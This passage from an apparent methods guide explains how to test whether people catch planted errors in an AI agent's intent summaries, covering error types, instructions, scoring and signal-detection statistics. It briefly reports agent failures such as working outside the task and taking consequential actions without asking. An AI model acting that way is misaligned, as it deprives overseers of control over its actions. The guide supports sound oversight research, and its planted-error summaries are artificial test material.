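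The experiment concerned explanations of food judgements, and predicting an AI's decision differs from answering questions about a text. It shows that a proxy can mislead, but it doesn't show that comprehension questions always will. It still gives testers a reason to collect the reviewer's verdict before asking any questions. Ghosh and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), asked participants about their understanding of each plan before the final verdict, which may have made them read it more carefully.

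### Where a detection score can mislead

Of the four measures, detection of seeded errors has the best claim to construct validity, because the reviewer does what approval requires: she compares the summary with what she wants and decides whether to let the agent proceed. But her score depends heavily on which errors the test includes. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved between 8 and 75 per cent of silent defects, depending on the task. If a tester changed only dates and amounts, the reviewer could catch every error and still overlook a missing exception in another summary.

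A participant could score well on an error-detection test by rejecting every summary. Researchers can guard against this by including correct summaries and asking participants to name the errors they find. They can also calculate sensitivity, which measures how well a participant distinguishes correct summaries from incorrect ones, separately from criterion, which measures how readily she rejects summaries in general. Participants may be more alert during a test than on an ordinary working day, so even a well-designed test may not show how often they would notice errors at work.

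In coding studies such as Dissanayake's, oversight counts as effective only if people fix the defect, and in four cases participants recognised a defect but failed to fix it. With an intent summary, people can stop the agent by recognising the error and rejecting the summary, so a tester should count the errors people identify and record the quality of any correction separately.

### What comprehension questions can add

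Comprehension questions can help explain why someone missed an error, which a detection rate doesn't do. Suppose the manager has approved the faulty summary and the tester then asks, "According to the summary, which teams will keep their idle licences?" The correct answer is "none". Her answer suggests where her review went wrong.

| Her answer | Probable reason for the miss | Change worth trying |
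|---|---|---|
| "None" | She understood the summary but did not compare it with her wishes | Show her original request beside the summary |
| "The design team" | She read her own exception into the text | Add a heading for exceptions |
| "I don't know" | She did not take in what the summary covered | Shorten it or show a few affected licences |

The same detection rate can therefore call for quite different changes. This way of reading the answers is a proposal that nobody seems to have tested on intent summaries. If a manager answers "none" and only then realises her mistake, the tester should record the realisation because it is useful for diagnosis, but still count the answer as a miss.

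Testers need to check their questions when every participant brings a different request. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared what users of coding agents and users of chatbots understood about the code they had produced, using questions that a language model wrote about each participant's program. For recall questions, the researchers checked that the correct answers occurred in the program and the wrong ones did not, and 99 to 100 per cent passed. Agent users understood less than chatbot users on three of the four types of question, so a test that used only one type might have led to a different conclusion. Testers of intent summaries could similarly ask separate questions about actions, limits and exceptions, and report a score for each.

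A participant's background is not a reliable substitute for these questions. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of 50 readers of AI-written plain-language summaries, education, health literacy and topic familiarity did not significantly predict comprehension scores. Results for detection were mixed. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience predicted accuracy, but the more skilled programmers in Dissanayake's experiment resolved more defects.

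Questions about exceptions and limits may predict detection better than questions about the main action. Almost everyone will know that the agent is going to cancel licences after 90 days, so that answer can't distinguish reviewers who catch errors from those who don't. The *phi coefficient*, a correlation for two yes-or-no results, makes this precise:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

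Here *a* is the number of people who answer correctly and catch the error, *b* the number who answer correctly but miss it, *c* the number who answer wrongly but catch it, and *d* the number who answer wrongly and miss it. A value of 0 means no relationship, and a value of 1 means a perfect one.

In an invented example, 100 people review the faulty summary and 40 catch the error. Ninety-five answer the question about days correctly, including 39 of those 40, which gives a φ of only 0.09. Even if all 40 answered correctly, φ would be only 0.19, because so few people get the question wrong. If 50 people answer the question about exceptions correctly, including 38 of the 40 who caught the error, φ is 0.73.

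Some of the correlation between comprehension and detection is automatic, because someone who has just noticed that the exception is missing will answer a question about exceptions correctly. To show that comprehension predicts detection, researchers would need to measure the two on different summaries. They could ask each person questions about one set, then have the same person approve or reject another set with no questions beforehand. People who scored higher on the questions would have to catch more errors than other people using the same display. A rise in both averages when the display changes, like the one Wu and colleagues found, would not be enough.

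A strong correlation would not be enough for a company to use the comprehension score in place of a detection rate. If a new display halved everyone's chance of catching an error, the correlation could be as high as before, because the same people would still catch the most errors. Even people with full marks might catch only 60 per cent of errors. The company would also need to know what share of errors people catch at each comprehension score, and to confirm those figures with new reviewers and new summaries.

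Such a study would need to be larger than most described so far. With 20 participants, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77, so the predictor could be useless or very good. With 100 participants, the interval narrows to between 0.34 and 0.63.

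## Designing and running a seeded-error test

Suppose the office manager's company wants to know whether its staff catch mistakes in the licence agent's summaries. The tester has seven decisions to make, and the early ones limit the later ones. For instance, if participants bring their own requests, the tester cannot show everyone the same error.

### Whose instructions to use

Participants can bring their own requests or work from assigned ones. Using their own requests is closer to daily use, because participants know the background and care about the result. But the tester then has to record what each participant wants before showing the summary, since reading a summary can change what people believe they wanted.

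After writing the request, the participant only needs to fill in a short form stating what the agent should do, what it must leave alone, what limits apply and when it should ask. Software then locks the answers. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used a similar order to study an AI system that rates teaching videos. Twelve experts scored every video alone, then saw the AI's scores, some of which the researchers had altered. However, the researchers settled their answer key after reading the AI's comments, so they had to run a second comparison against the experts' unaided scores.

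Filling in the form may improve detection. A manager who has just written "leave the design team alone" is more likely to notice if the summary omits that exception. The tester can reduce this effect by collecting requests a few days before the review, but the delay makes the test less realistic, since real users see the summary within seconds. Another option is to give the form to only half the participants and plant errors that contradict what people wrote in their requests. The request then records what each person intended, and participants can confirm afterwards that they meant what they wrote. The difference in detection rates between the two halves shows how much the form helped.

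With assigned requests, all participants can see the same summaries, so the tester can compare two displays or two kinds of error fairly. But participants have to learn someone else's requirements, which is easier when the material is familiar. Kortum and colleagues put famous people such as Mark Twain and Bill Gates on their mock ballots so that voters would know the names as well as they know those of real politicians. The tester should leave the assigned request on the screen only if the real product shows the user's request beside the summary.

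Participants' own requests are the better choice for estimating how often staff catch errors, and assigned requests for comparing displays.

### Which errors to plant

A correct summary would read: "I will cancel all software licences unused for 90 days, except the design team's, and ask you before spending more than $500." Each version below contains one error. Severity 1 means someone can fix the result in minutes, severity 2 means it wastes money or hours of work, and severity 3 means it is irreversible or stops many people from working.

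| Error | Summary the participant sees | Result if approved | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | "I will cancel all software licences unused for 90 days and ask you before spending more than $500." | Designers lose software they need | 2 |
| Changed quantity | "I will cancel all software licences unused for 30 days, except the design team's, and ask you before spending more than $500." | People who use a program every other month have to ask for it back | 1 |
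| Swapped person or object | "I will cancel all software licences unused for 90 days, except the sales team's, and ask you before spending more than $500." | Designers lose software and the sales team keeps licences it doesn't use | 2 |
| Widened scope | "I will cancel all software licences and cloud storage accounts unused for 90 days, except the design team's, and ask you before spending more than $500." | Archived files may disappear for good | 3 |
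| Reversed condition | "I will cancel all software licences used in the past 90 days, except the design team's, and ask you before spending more than $500." | Most of the company loses the programs it works with | 3 |
| Invented permission | "I will cancel all software licences unused for 90 days, except the design team's, and ask you before spending more than $500, apart from cancellation fees, which you have approved." | The company pays fees that nobody authorised | 2 |

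The grade depends on the consequences, not the size of the edit. Changing 90 days to 89 would hardly matter, while adding two zeros to the spending limit could be ruinous. People who know the work should grade the items before anyone sees the results.

The tester should report detection separately for each grade, because the worst errors may be the hardest to catch. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 types of agent failure. The users expected the more severe types to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. These are expectations, not measured detection rates, but if the users are right, an average over all errors would make the review step look safer than it is.

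The agent's real errors are better than invented ones because they have the wording and position that users will see. The tester can run the agent on several hundred past requests, compare each summary with its request, and choose seeded errors from those found, keeping each type in the same proportion. Asking users what has gone wrong is a poor substitute. Only 36 of Mittal's 73 participants described a specific failure when asked to recall one, and how often they recalled each type of failure was unrelated to how many recognised it after reading an example.

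A company with a new agent and no logs could start from Mittal's taxonomy, built from 163,487 Reddit posts. Of the 6,623 reports of failures in those posts, 13.0 per cent concerned ignored instructions, 7.5 per cent work outside the task, and 4.2 per cent consequential actions taken without asking. The company should not use these percentages to decide how many errors of each type to plant, because the number of reports was unrelated to how many participants had experienced each failure. The test should leave out the failures in 11.5 per cent of the reports, where the agent departed from the expected course, often from a plan the user had approved, because reading the summary more carefully would not have helped.

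If there are too few real errors, the tester can add some by making small edits to accurate summaries. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model do this to AI-written answers. They told it to change as little as possible, smooth over any gap the edit left and log the change. In one example, a command to delete inactive users from a database became a command to delete all users.

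Some planted errors are not actually errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 92 per cent of the altered technical answers were wrong, compared with only 59 per cent of the altered creative writing. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of the 34 scores they had altered. Two people who did not write the errors should therefore confirm that each faulty summary contains exactly one and that the correct summaries contain none.

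The errors can also be too easy. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the AI systems quickly reached the maximum score, so Litvak had to delete information from the papers as well as insert mistakes. Every system missed the same seven of the final errors, all of which were omissions. People may do better or worse than AI reviewers, but a test without omissions probably overestimates how well they detect errors.

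A pilot with a few participants will reveal errors that everyone catches. Removing those is less risky than removing errors that nobody catches. Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors after their pilot because so few people found them, which made sense for comparing two assistants. A company that did the same when estimating how well it is protected against errors would leave out the ones people are most likely to miss.

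Finally, each type of error should appear in several tasks. Ghosh and colleagues planted a different type in each faulty plan, so they couldn't separate the effect of the type from that of the task. Zheng and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by rotating 18 broken requirements through 18 schedules, so that each one reached 20 participants. The position of the error should vary too, because people in the library election were more likely to notice an altered contest near the top of the ballot.

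### How many errors each person sees

If 2 per cent of the agent's summaries are wrong in daily use, a test with the same error rate needs 15,000 reviews to produce 300 chances to catch an error. With errors in half the summaries, 600 reviews would be enough, but participants would soon expect errors and look harder for them than people do when errors are rare.

Two invented designs illustrate the choice, each producing 300 chances to notice an error. In the first, 300 people each review ten summaries, one of them faulty. In the second, 30 people each review 20 summaries, ten of them faulty. The first takes five times as much reading and ten times as many participants. The second gives less information than 300 independent chances would, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Also, someone who catches the first error in the second design knows from then on that the summaries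 can be wrong, and adding participants would not solve that problem.

One seeded error per person is better for estimating how often people notice errors in ordinary use. The faulty summary should come after several correct ones, at a position that varies between participants. Several errors per person are acceptable when participants already know they are looking for errors, or when the test compares types of error. A compromise is to plant two or three errors, use only the first for the main result, and check the later ones for signs that people became more alert.

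### What to tell participants

The tester can leave errors unmentioned, warn participants that the agent makes mistakes, or instruct them to search for errors. As in the ballot experiments, the first option measures what people notice by habit, and the last measures what they are able to notice.

Participants can also be warned that the assistant may be wrong without being told that errors were planted. Dong and colleagues told their experts that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but not that anyone had altered the scores. The experts could partly tell the altered scores from sound ones: given one of each, picked at random, they would agree less with the altered score about 77 per cent of the time. Since every expert received the warning, the study cannot show whether it helped. Many products carry a similar notice, and a test that includes a warning may be the most realistic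 for them.

Research on phishing, in which criminals send emails posing as someone trustworthy, shows how much the instructions can matter. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people played the part of someone managing 50 emails, and only half knew that the study was about phishing. Those who knew handled the phishing emails better and took longer to decide. They had become better at telling phishing from real emails, not just more suspicious of everything. A tester therefore can't estimate ordinary performance by taking the result from people told to look for errors and subtracting an allowance for extra suspicion. In *The design of phishing studies*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment of the same size and design, and warn that both the instructions and the choice of emails limit how far such results generalise.

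Every test should randomly assign participants to at least two groups, one that knows nothing about the errors and one told to search for them. The invented results below show why one group is not enough.

| Errors named, uninformed group | Errors named, search group | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | People can find the errors but don't usually look | A pointed question before approval |
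| 30% | 35% | The errors are hard to find even for someone looking | A clearer summary, or the request shown beside it |
| 85% | 90% | People check well, or the test was too easy | Harder errors, and a check on whether people guessed the purpose |

The two groups should see the same summaries with the same errors, so that only the instructions differ. No one should be in both groups. If there are too few participants for that, everyone should do the uninformed part first, because people who have already been told to look for errors may keep looking for them.

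The uninformed group needs a description that is true but incomplete, such as "You will be trying out an assistant that manages software licences." Experimenters could tell the search group, "Your job is to find any difference between each summary and what you want. There may be none."

### Recreating the working day

A manager approves summaries in the middle of other work, so a participant with nothing else to do will probably read them more carefully than a manager would. The tester can give participants a main job, such as answering messages from colleagues, and have the summaries arrive while they work. The deadline should apply to the main job, such as 40 minutes to answer a set of messages, because a countdown beside each summary would add pressure that the real product doesn't have.

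Forced delays distort the result in the other direction. In Zheng's experiment, participants had to spend at least 20 seconds with the reply before they could open the evaluation page. Average reading times were well above that, so the delay probably made little difference overall, but it prevented participants from approving the reply instantly, which is the behavior a company would most want to know about.

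Bonuses are hard to get right because paying people for each error they find encourages them to be too suspicious. If they are paid for each correct decision instead, they can earn most of the bonus by approving everything without checking when errors are rare. Ghosh and colleagues offered a bonus for high-quality feedback on the AI's work, which may have encouraged people to look for something to criticise. Zheng promised a bonus for careful answers, which was more neutral, and paid it to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks.

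A better bonus depends on the whole job. The tester might promise £2 if the right licences are cancelled and the messages answered by the end of the session. Participants then lose the bonus if they miss an error or keep sending back good summaries until time runs out. The offer doesn't mention errors, so both groups can receive it.

Most of the summaries should be correct so that the tester can count false alarms, which Litvak's study did not do. One AI system in that study made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 of the 100 planted errors, but nobody checked how many of its other comments were justified. Some correct summaries should include harmless rewording, such as "subscriptions" for "licences", to show whether people reject a summary just because its wording differs from theirs.

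If participants bring their own requests, the agent will also make mistakes that nobody planted. The tester has to find and correct these beforehand. Dong and colleagues faced the same problem and left out six unaltered scores that were too far from their answer key to count as correct.

### What counts as catching an error

The tester can count rejections, errors named or errors corrected. Rejections are the easiest to record because software can count them, but people often reject a faulty text without having spotted its error, as in Zheng's experiment.

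The main measure should be whether participants name the error. When a participant sends a summary back, the screen should show the question "What should change?" with an empty box, since a list of possible problems would give the answer away. The tester can record separately whether the participant's correction would fix the summary.

Two people should then code the comments without knowing which group each participant was in. They need the request, the recorded intention, the summary and the comment, but shouldn't be told whether the summary was seeded. For each comment, they decide whether it identifies a real difference between the summary and the intention and, if so, what that difference is. The tester can match their answers to the planted errors afterwards.

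The tester can sort comments into Zheng's six categories: naming the error, asking to check a requirement, falsely claiming an error, stating a personal preference, asking for information, and saying nothing of substance. Zheng's two coders agreed almost perfectly on whether a comment named the error, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.98 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). They agreed less often on requests to check (0.79) and false claims (0.76), so the tester should settle the rules for those categories first. For example, "Are you sure about the design team?" points to the error without asserting it. It could reasonably count as a catch, because it would stop the agent, but the tester has to decide before seeing the results.

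*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for how AI agents recover from errors, gives human reviewers instructions that would also work well in a summary test. Reviewers use only the case file, work alone until both have answered, and choose "Unsure" when the record doesn't settle a question. They also accept only the user's own words as consent. Reviewers in a summary test would similarly decide whether a participant had named the error using only the participant's own words. "Please redo this part" would not count, even if the participant had clicked on the faulty sentence.

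Once participants have reviewed every summary, the tester can ask what they noticed, starting with an open question such as "Did anything seem wrong with any of the summaries?" The tester should explain each error only after they have answered, then ask whether they noticed it, suspected something or noticed nothing. Participants should know that their answers won't affect their pay.

These answers can't replace the written comments, because people can overstate in hindsight what they noticed, but they may reveal errors that people saw and let pass. Zheng's participants had named 72 per cent of the errors they later claimed to have noticed, and no more than 4 per cent of those they didn't claim to have noticed.

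### Protecting the participants

Approving a faulty summary must not harm anyone. If the tester assigns the requests, the approve button can just record the decision. If participants use their own requests, the agent must either do nothing or act on the corrected summary, and the tester should check this on a dummy account first. Participants' own requests may also contain confidential information, so participants need to know who will read them.

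An uninformed group can't give full consent in advance. Participants can agree to a study that withholds some details, then decide once these are explained at the end whether the tester may keep their data. An ethics committee or equivalent independent reviewer should approve the arrangement. In a workplace test, managers should see only group results, because a missed error could otherwise end up in someone's appraisal.

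In the debriefing, the researchers should show participants every planted error beside the correct version, so that nobody leaves with a false idea of what they asked for. They should also explain that they wrote the errors to be plausible and that many people miss them. Finally, they should ask participants not to tell colleagues who have yet to take part about the test.

### A sample protocol

This protocol tests the licence agent with participants' own requests. The number of participants depends on the detection rate the company needs to demonstrate.

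1. **Recruit.** Invite people who manage software or purchasing at work. Assign them at random to the uninformed group or the search group.
2. **Record intentions.** Three days before the session, each participant writes ten requests to the agent. For each one, they list what must happen, what must not, any limits, and when the agent should ask. Lock the answers.
3. **Prepare the summaries.** Have the agent summarise all ten requests. Two testers compare the summaries with the locked answers and correct any mistakes.
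4. **Plant one error.** Choose one of the ten requests at random, then an error type that fits it, in proportion to the agent's logged failures. A request without an exception can't have one dropped. One tester edits the summary, and another confirms that it contains exactly one error and grades its severity.
5. **Set the order.** Put the faulty summary at a random position from fourth to ninth.
6. **Give the instructions.** Tell the uninformed group that they are trying out an assistant. Tell the search group to look for differences and that there may be none.
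7. **Run the session.** Participants answer colleagues' messages for 40 minutes while the summaries arrive. They approve each summary or send it back and write what should change. They can see their original request only if the real product shows it.
8. **Ask what they noticed.** Ask what they thought the study was about and whether anything seemed wrong. Then explain the error and ask whether they noticed it.
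9. **Debrief.** Show the correct summary, answer questions and offer to delete their data.
10. **Score.** Two coders who don't know the groups work separately, then settle their disagreements. The main result is the share of planted errors named by the uninformed group. Report the search group's rate, false alarms, and results by type and severity beside it.

The tester should write down the main result, the coding rules and the reasons for excluding anyone before the first session.

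### Faults that invalidate a study

| Fault | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| A planted error is not an error | Participants say at the debriefing that they would have been happy with the summary |
| Some "correct" summaries are wrong | Objections cluster on the same few summaries, and the coders find them justified |
| Clumsy editing gives the errors away | People who see the summaries without the requests can still pick out the faulty ones |
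| The errors are too easy | Nearly everyone in the uninformed group catches every type |
| The uninformed group guessed the purpose | Participants mention planted errors when asked what the study was about, or catch far more after the first one |
| The tester recorded intentions too late | The form's timestamp is later than the summary's, or the answers repeat the summary's wording |
| Each error type appears in only one task | Nobody can say whether a low rate is due to the type or the task |
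| Rejections count as catches | The reported detection rate is well above the share of errors that participants named |
| The bonus rewards suspicion | Participants send back far more correct summaries than users of the real product do |
| The coders knew the groups | A new coder who sees no group labels finds a smaller difference between them |
| The tester excluded careless participants | Most of those excluded had approved the faulty summary |

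Excluding people who answer too quickly is a mistake in this test. Researchers often do so because hasty answers provide little information about the question under study. Here, though, approving without reading is one of the behaviours the test is meant to measure, so excluding the people who do it raises the detection rate without making anyone safer.

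## Analysing the results

A reviewer who sends back every summary has a detection rate of 100 per cent, but she also prevents the agent from completing any work. The tester therefore needs both the detection rate, or hit rate, *H*, and the false-alarm rate, *F*.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory uses these two rates to separate a reviewer's ability to spot errors from her general tendency to reject summaries. It assumes that her suspicion varies from one summary to the next, following a normal distribution, and is higher on average when the summary contains an error. She rejects a summary when her suspicion passes a threshold.

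*Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between her average suspicion of erroneous summaries and her average suspicion of correct ones, measured in standard deviations. *Criterion*, c, is how far her threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z is the inverse normal function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Spreadsheets calculate it with NORM.S.INV. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approving summaries, and a negative c means that she leans towards rejecting them. Someone who rejects 90 per cent of all summaries without reading them has a detection rate of 90 per cent, but her d′ is 0 and her c is −1.28.

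In the earlier invented example, the office manager caught 7 of 10 errors and sent back 19 of 190 correct summaries. With *H* = 0.70 and *F* = 0.10, her d′ is 1.81 and her c is 0.38. Suppose a colleague reviews the same summaries, catches 9 of the errors and sends back 57 correct summaries. His detection rate is 90 per cent, compared with her 70, but his d′ is also 1.81, so he is no better at recognising errors. His c is −0.38, which means he objects on weaker grounds. He catches two more errors than she does but sends back 38 more correct summaries, which may be worthwhile if missing an error has serious consequences.

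In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using this theory to study how well people oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either sensitivity or the tendency to report errors. They also note that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before studying whether people detect unfair outputs. In a test of intent summaries, the standard is the participant's recorded intention.

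Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) can change separately. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training raised analysts' d′ for recognising AI-generated images by 0.36, with no significant change in c. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found the opposite pattern when 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who received an AI system's recommendation needed less evidence to answer yes than people working alone, but neither their sensitivity nor their overall accuracy differed significantly. A tester who measured only accuracy would have missed the effect. Knowing more about the task was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion.

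A low d′ is a reason to change the display, while a good d′ with a high c is a reason to try a pointed question or practice with frequent errors first.

### What the clarifying questions changed

In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, an assistant asked half the participants questions before advising them. The published data show how this analysis works. In the table, any request for a change counts as a rejection.

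| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| *H*: rejected a faulty reply | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| *F*: rejected a correct reply | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| z(*H*) | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| z(*F*) | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| d′ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.38 |

After answering questions, participants rejected fewer faulty replies, but also fewer correct ones. On these pooled figures, the questions made people more willing to approve replies, but no worse at telling faulty ones from correct ones. Sensitivity (d′) was low in both groups. Given one faulty and one correct reply, someone with a d′ of 0.56 would pick out the faulty one about 65 per cent of the time, and someone with a d′ of 0.66 about 68 per cent.

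The evidence that the criterion changed is stronger than the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. If every reply counts as an independent observation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise in c runs from 0.14 to 0.61. The interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.37 to 0.56, so we can't rule out that the questions reduced sensitivity considerably.

Some of the extra approvals probably reflect better advice rather than a lower standard, which may also explain part of the change in c. People often asked for changes because they wanted something different, and the assistant that asked questions gave them advice closer to their tastes. They made requests based on preference in 11 per cent of trials with this assistant, compared with 19 per cent when the assistant asked nothing.

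The pooled figures also combine errors in parts of the decision that participants had discussed with errors elsewhere. After answering questions, participants rejected 40 per cent of replies with the first kind of error and 57 per cent of those with the second. Using the same false-alarm rate of 0.24 for both gives a d′ of 0.45 for the first kind and 0.88 for the second. The 0.45 is lower than the 0.56 for people who answered no questions, so the questions may have made some errors harder to notice after all. But participants may instead have needed stronger evidence before objecting on topics they thought they had settled. Rejections of whole replies cannot separate these explanations, because correct replies contain no errors and so cannot give a separate false-alarm rate for each kind.

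### One rule for both rates

Counting every request for a change as a rejection overstates how many people noticed the error, because it includes people who never saw it. Researchers can score the same experiment more strictly in two ways. They can count a rejection only if the participant selected the faulty paragraph for changes, and a false alarm whenever the participant selected a sound one. Or they can count only written claims that the reply broke a requirement.

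| What counts as an objection | Group | *H* | *F* | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any request for a change | No questions | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| | Questions first | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Selecting the paragraph | No questions | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| | Questions first | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Claiming a broken requirement | No questions | 0.38 | about 0.01 | about 2.0 | about 1.3 |
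| | Questions first | 0.30 | about 0.01 | about 1.8 | about 1.4 |

The criterion rises under every rule, which makes that finding more believable. Sensitivity is far higher under the last rule because people almost never invented a violation. Under that rule it also falls slightly after questions instead of rising, but this means little. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is about three comments in each group, and going from two to four would lower d′ by about a quarter of a point. When false alarms are this rare, the tester should report the counts and not rely on d′.

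*H* and *F* must be calculated using the same scoring rule. Pairing the 38 per cent of errors that people named with the 39 per cent of correct replies they sent back gives a d′ just below zero, which would wrongly suggest that they could not tell faulty replies from correct ones.

Studies also define hits and false alarms differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting wrong advice. Converting to the definitions used here leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a reader who overlooked the difference would mistake reviewers who are reluctant to accept advice for trusting ones.

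A low d′ can result from reviewers not reading the summaries as well as from errors that are hard to see. Suppose reviewers who read carefully catch 90 per cent of errors and reject 5 per cent of correct summaries, which gives a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. If they instead approve half of all summaries without reading them, the rates fall to 45 and 2.5 per cent, d′ drops to 1.83 and c rises to 1.04. Because not reading changes both d′ and c, the tester still needs to compare the results with those of the group told to search for errors.

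### How precise is a single rate?

Any observed rate would have come out somewhat differently with other participants. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. Tests of this kind often have small samples or rates near 0 or 100 per cent, for which the Wilson interval works well. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* errors, its limits are

[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

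In Anthropic's coding experiment, 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command, and the interval runs from 11.6 to 15.8 per cent. Small studies are much less precise. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, and the interval runs from 35 to 72 per cent. Even if 20 people each saw one error and all caught it, the interval would start at 84 per cent.

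These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. A larger sample would not supply the false-alarm rate missing from Anthropic's results, and without it nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity:

| If testers refused this share of harmless commands | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| 13.6% | 0.00 | 1.10 |

Users reject 3 per cent of permission requests in ordinary use, which suggests that the testers had some ability to recognise danger. But those users were different people doing different work. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often as dangerous ones, they could barely tell the two apart. The criterion is high in every row, so the testers were clearly inclined to approve.

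### Several answers from one person

The interval formula assumes that observations are independent. Ten answers from one careful reviewer are not, because if she catches the first error, she will probably catch the others. Answers from different people about the same summary are not independent either. If 50 people all catch the same easy-to-spot error, their answers provide good evidence about that error but not about errors in general.

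The *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, roughly corrects for repeated answers from one person, where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. Suppose 30 people each see ten errors and catch 60 per cent of them. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 300 observations carry about as much information as 107 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 5.5 to 9.3 percentage points.

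A *mixed-effects model* accounts for differences between people and between summaries at the same time. Zheng and colleagues used one in which the chance of accepting a reply depended on whether the assistant had asked questions and where the error was, with an adjustment for each participant and each scenario. The model treats the participants as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much people vary, so it doesn't count three responses from one trusting participant as evidence from three people.

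The tester can estimate sensitivity and criterion with a model of the same kind:

P(reject) = Φ(d′*x* − c + *u* + *v*)

Φ reverses z and converts standard deviations back into a share. *x* is ½ for an erroneous summary and −½ for a correct one. The terms *u* and *v* allow for a reviewer who rejects more than most and a summary that attracts more objections than most. Without them, the formula gives exactly the *H* and *F* used above. A fuller version also allows d′ to differ between people.

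Such a model avoids a distortion caused by pooling. The manager and her colleague each have a d′ of 1.81, but averaging their rates gives *H* = 0.80 and *F* = 0.20, which correspond to a d′ of only 1.68. The gap grows as people's criteria differ more. Two reviewers who both have a d′ of 2, with criteria of 1 and −1, appear to have a d′ of 1.28 when pooled.

Calculating d′ separately for each person isn't a good alternative when each sees few errors. The formula fails if someone catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual correction replaces each rate with (count + 0.5)/(trials + 1), as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does for people guessing whether their teammates are AI. But in a session with one erroneous summary and nine correct ones, someone who approves all ten gets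 an *H* of 0.25, an *F* of 0.05 and a d′ of 0.97, despite showing no ability to tell them apart.

The model's main estimate describes a typical reviewer, but the company needs the average across all its reviewers. If the typical reviewer catches 84 per cent of errors and reviewers vary with a standard deviation of 1 on the model's scale, the average is 76 per cent. The tester should therefore use the model to predict the catch rate for each kind of reviewer and summary, then average those predictions.

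A statistical model cannot make up for having too few different errors. A useful check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one item at a time. Chen, Zheng and colleagues did this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that audited another system's restaurant recommendations. The study had 4,551 judgements but only 19 tasks. Each step towards a more detailed account of the recommender's work multiplied by 1.44 the odds that an auditor would reject a correct recommendation. That figure stayed between 1.40 and 1.49 whichever task was left out, so no single task produced the result.

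### Which errors and which reviewers

Breaking down the results by error type and severity shows differences that are not visible in the overall rate. In the invented results below, 300 uninformed participants each saw one seeded error.

| Error type | Severity | Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed quantity | 1 | 72 of 90 | 80% | 71–87% |
| Dropped exception | 2 | 27 of 90 | 30% | 22–40% |
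| Swapped person or object | 2 | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55–82% |
| Invented permission | 2 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Widened scope | 3 | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31–60% |
| Reversed condition | 3 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| All errors | | 168 of 300 | 56% | 50–62% |

The overall rate of 56 per cent describes this review step poorly, because reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mildest errors, 40 per cent of those with severity 2 and 60 per cent of the worst. Even the 60 per cent figure combines rates of 45 and 90 per cent. The manager whose agent drops an exception has a 30 per cent chance of noticing.

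The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. If the developers stopped the agent from changing quantities, the rate would fall from 56 to 46 per cent, even though fewer errors would reach the reviewers and they would be just as good at noticing the rest. A company that tracks only the overall rate could mistake this improvement for a decline.

False alarms can't be split by error type, because a correct summary has no error. The tester can report a single false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate for each type. With only 20 errors of one type, the confidence interval for its detection rate is so wide that the result is mainly a reason to test that type again. Some types will also have unusually high or low detection rates by chance, so the tester should decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

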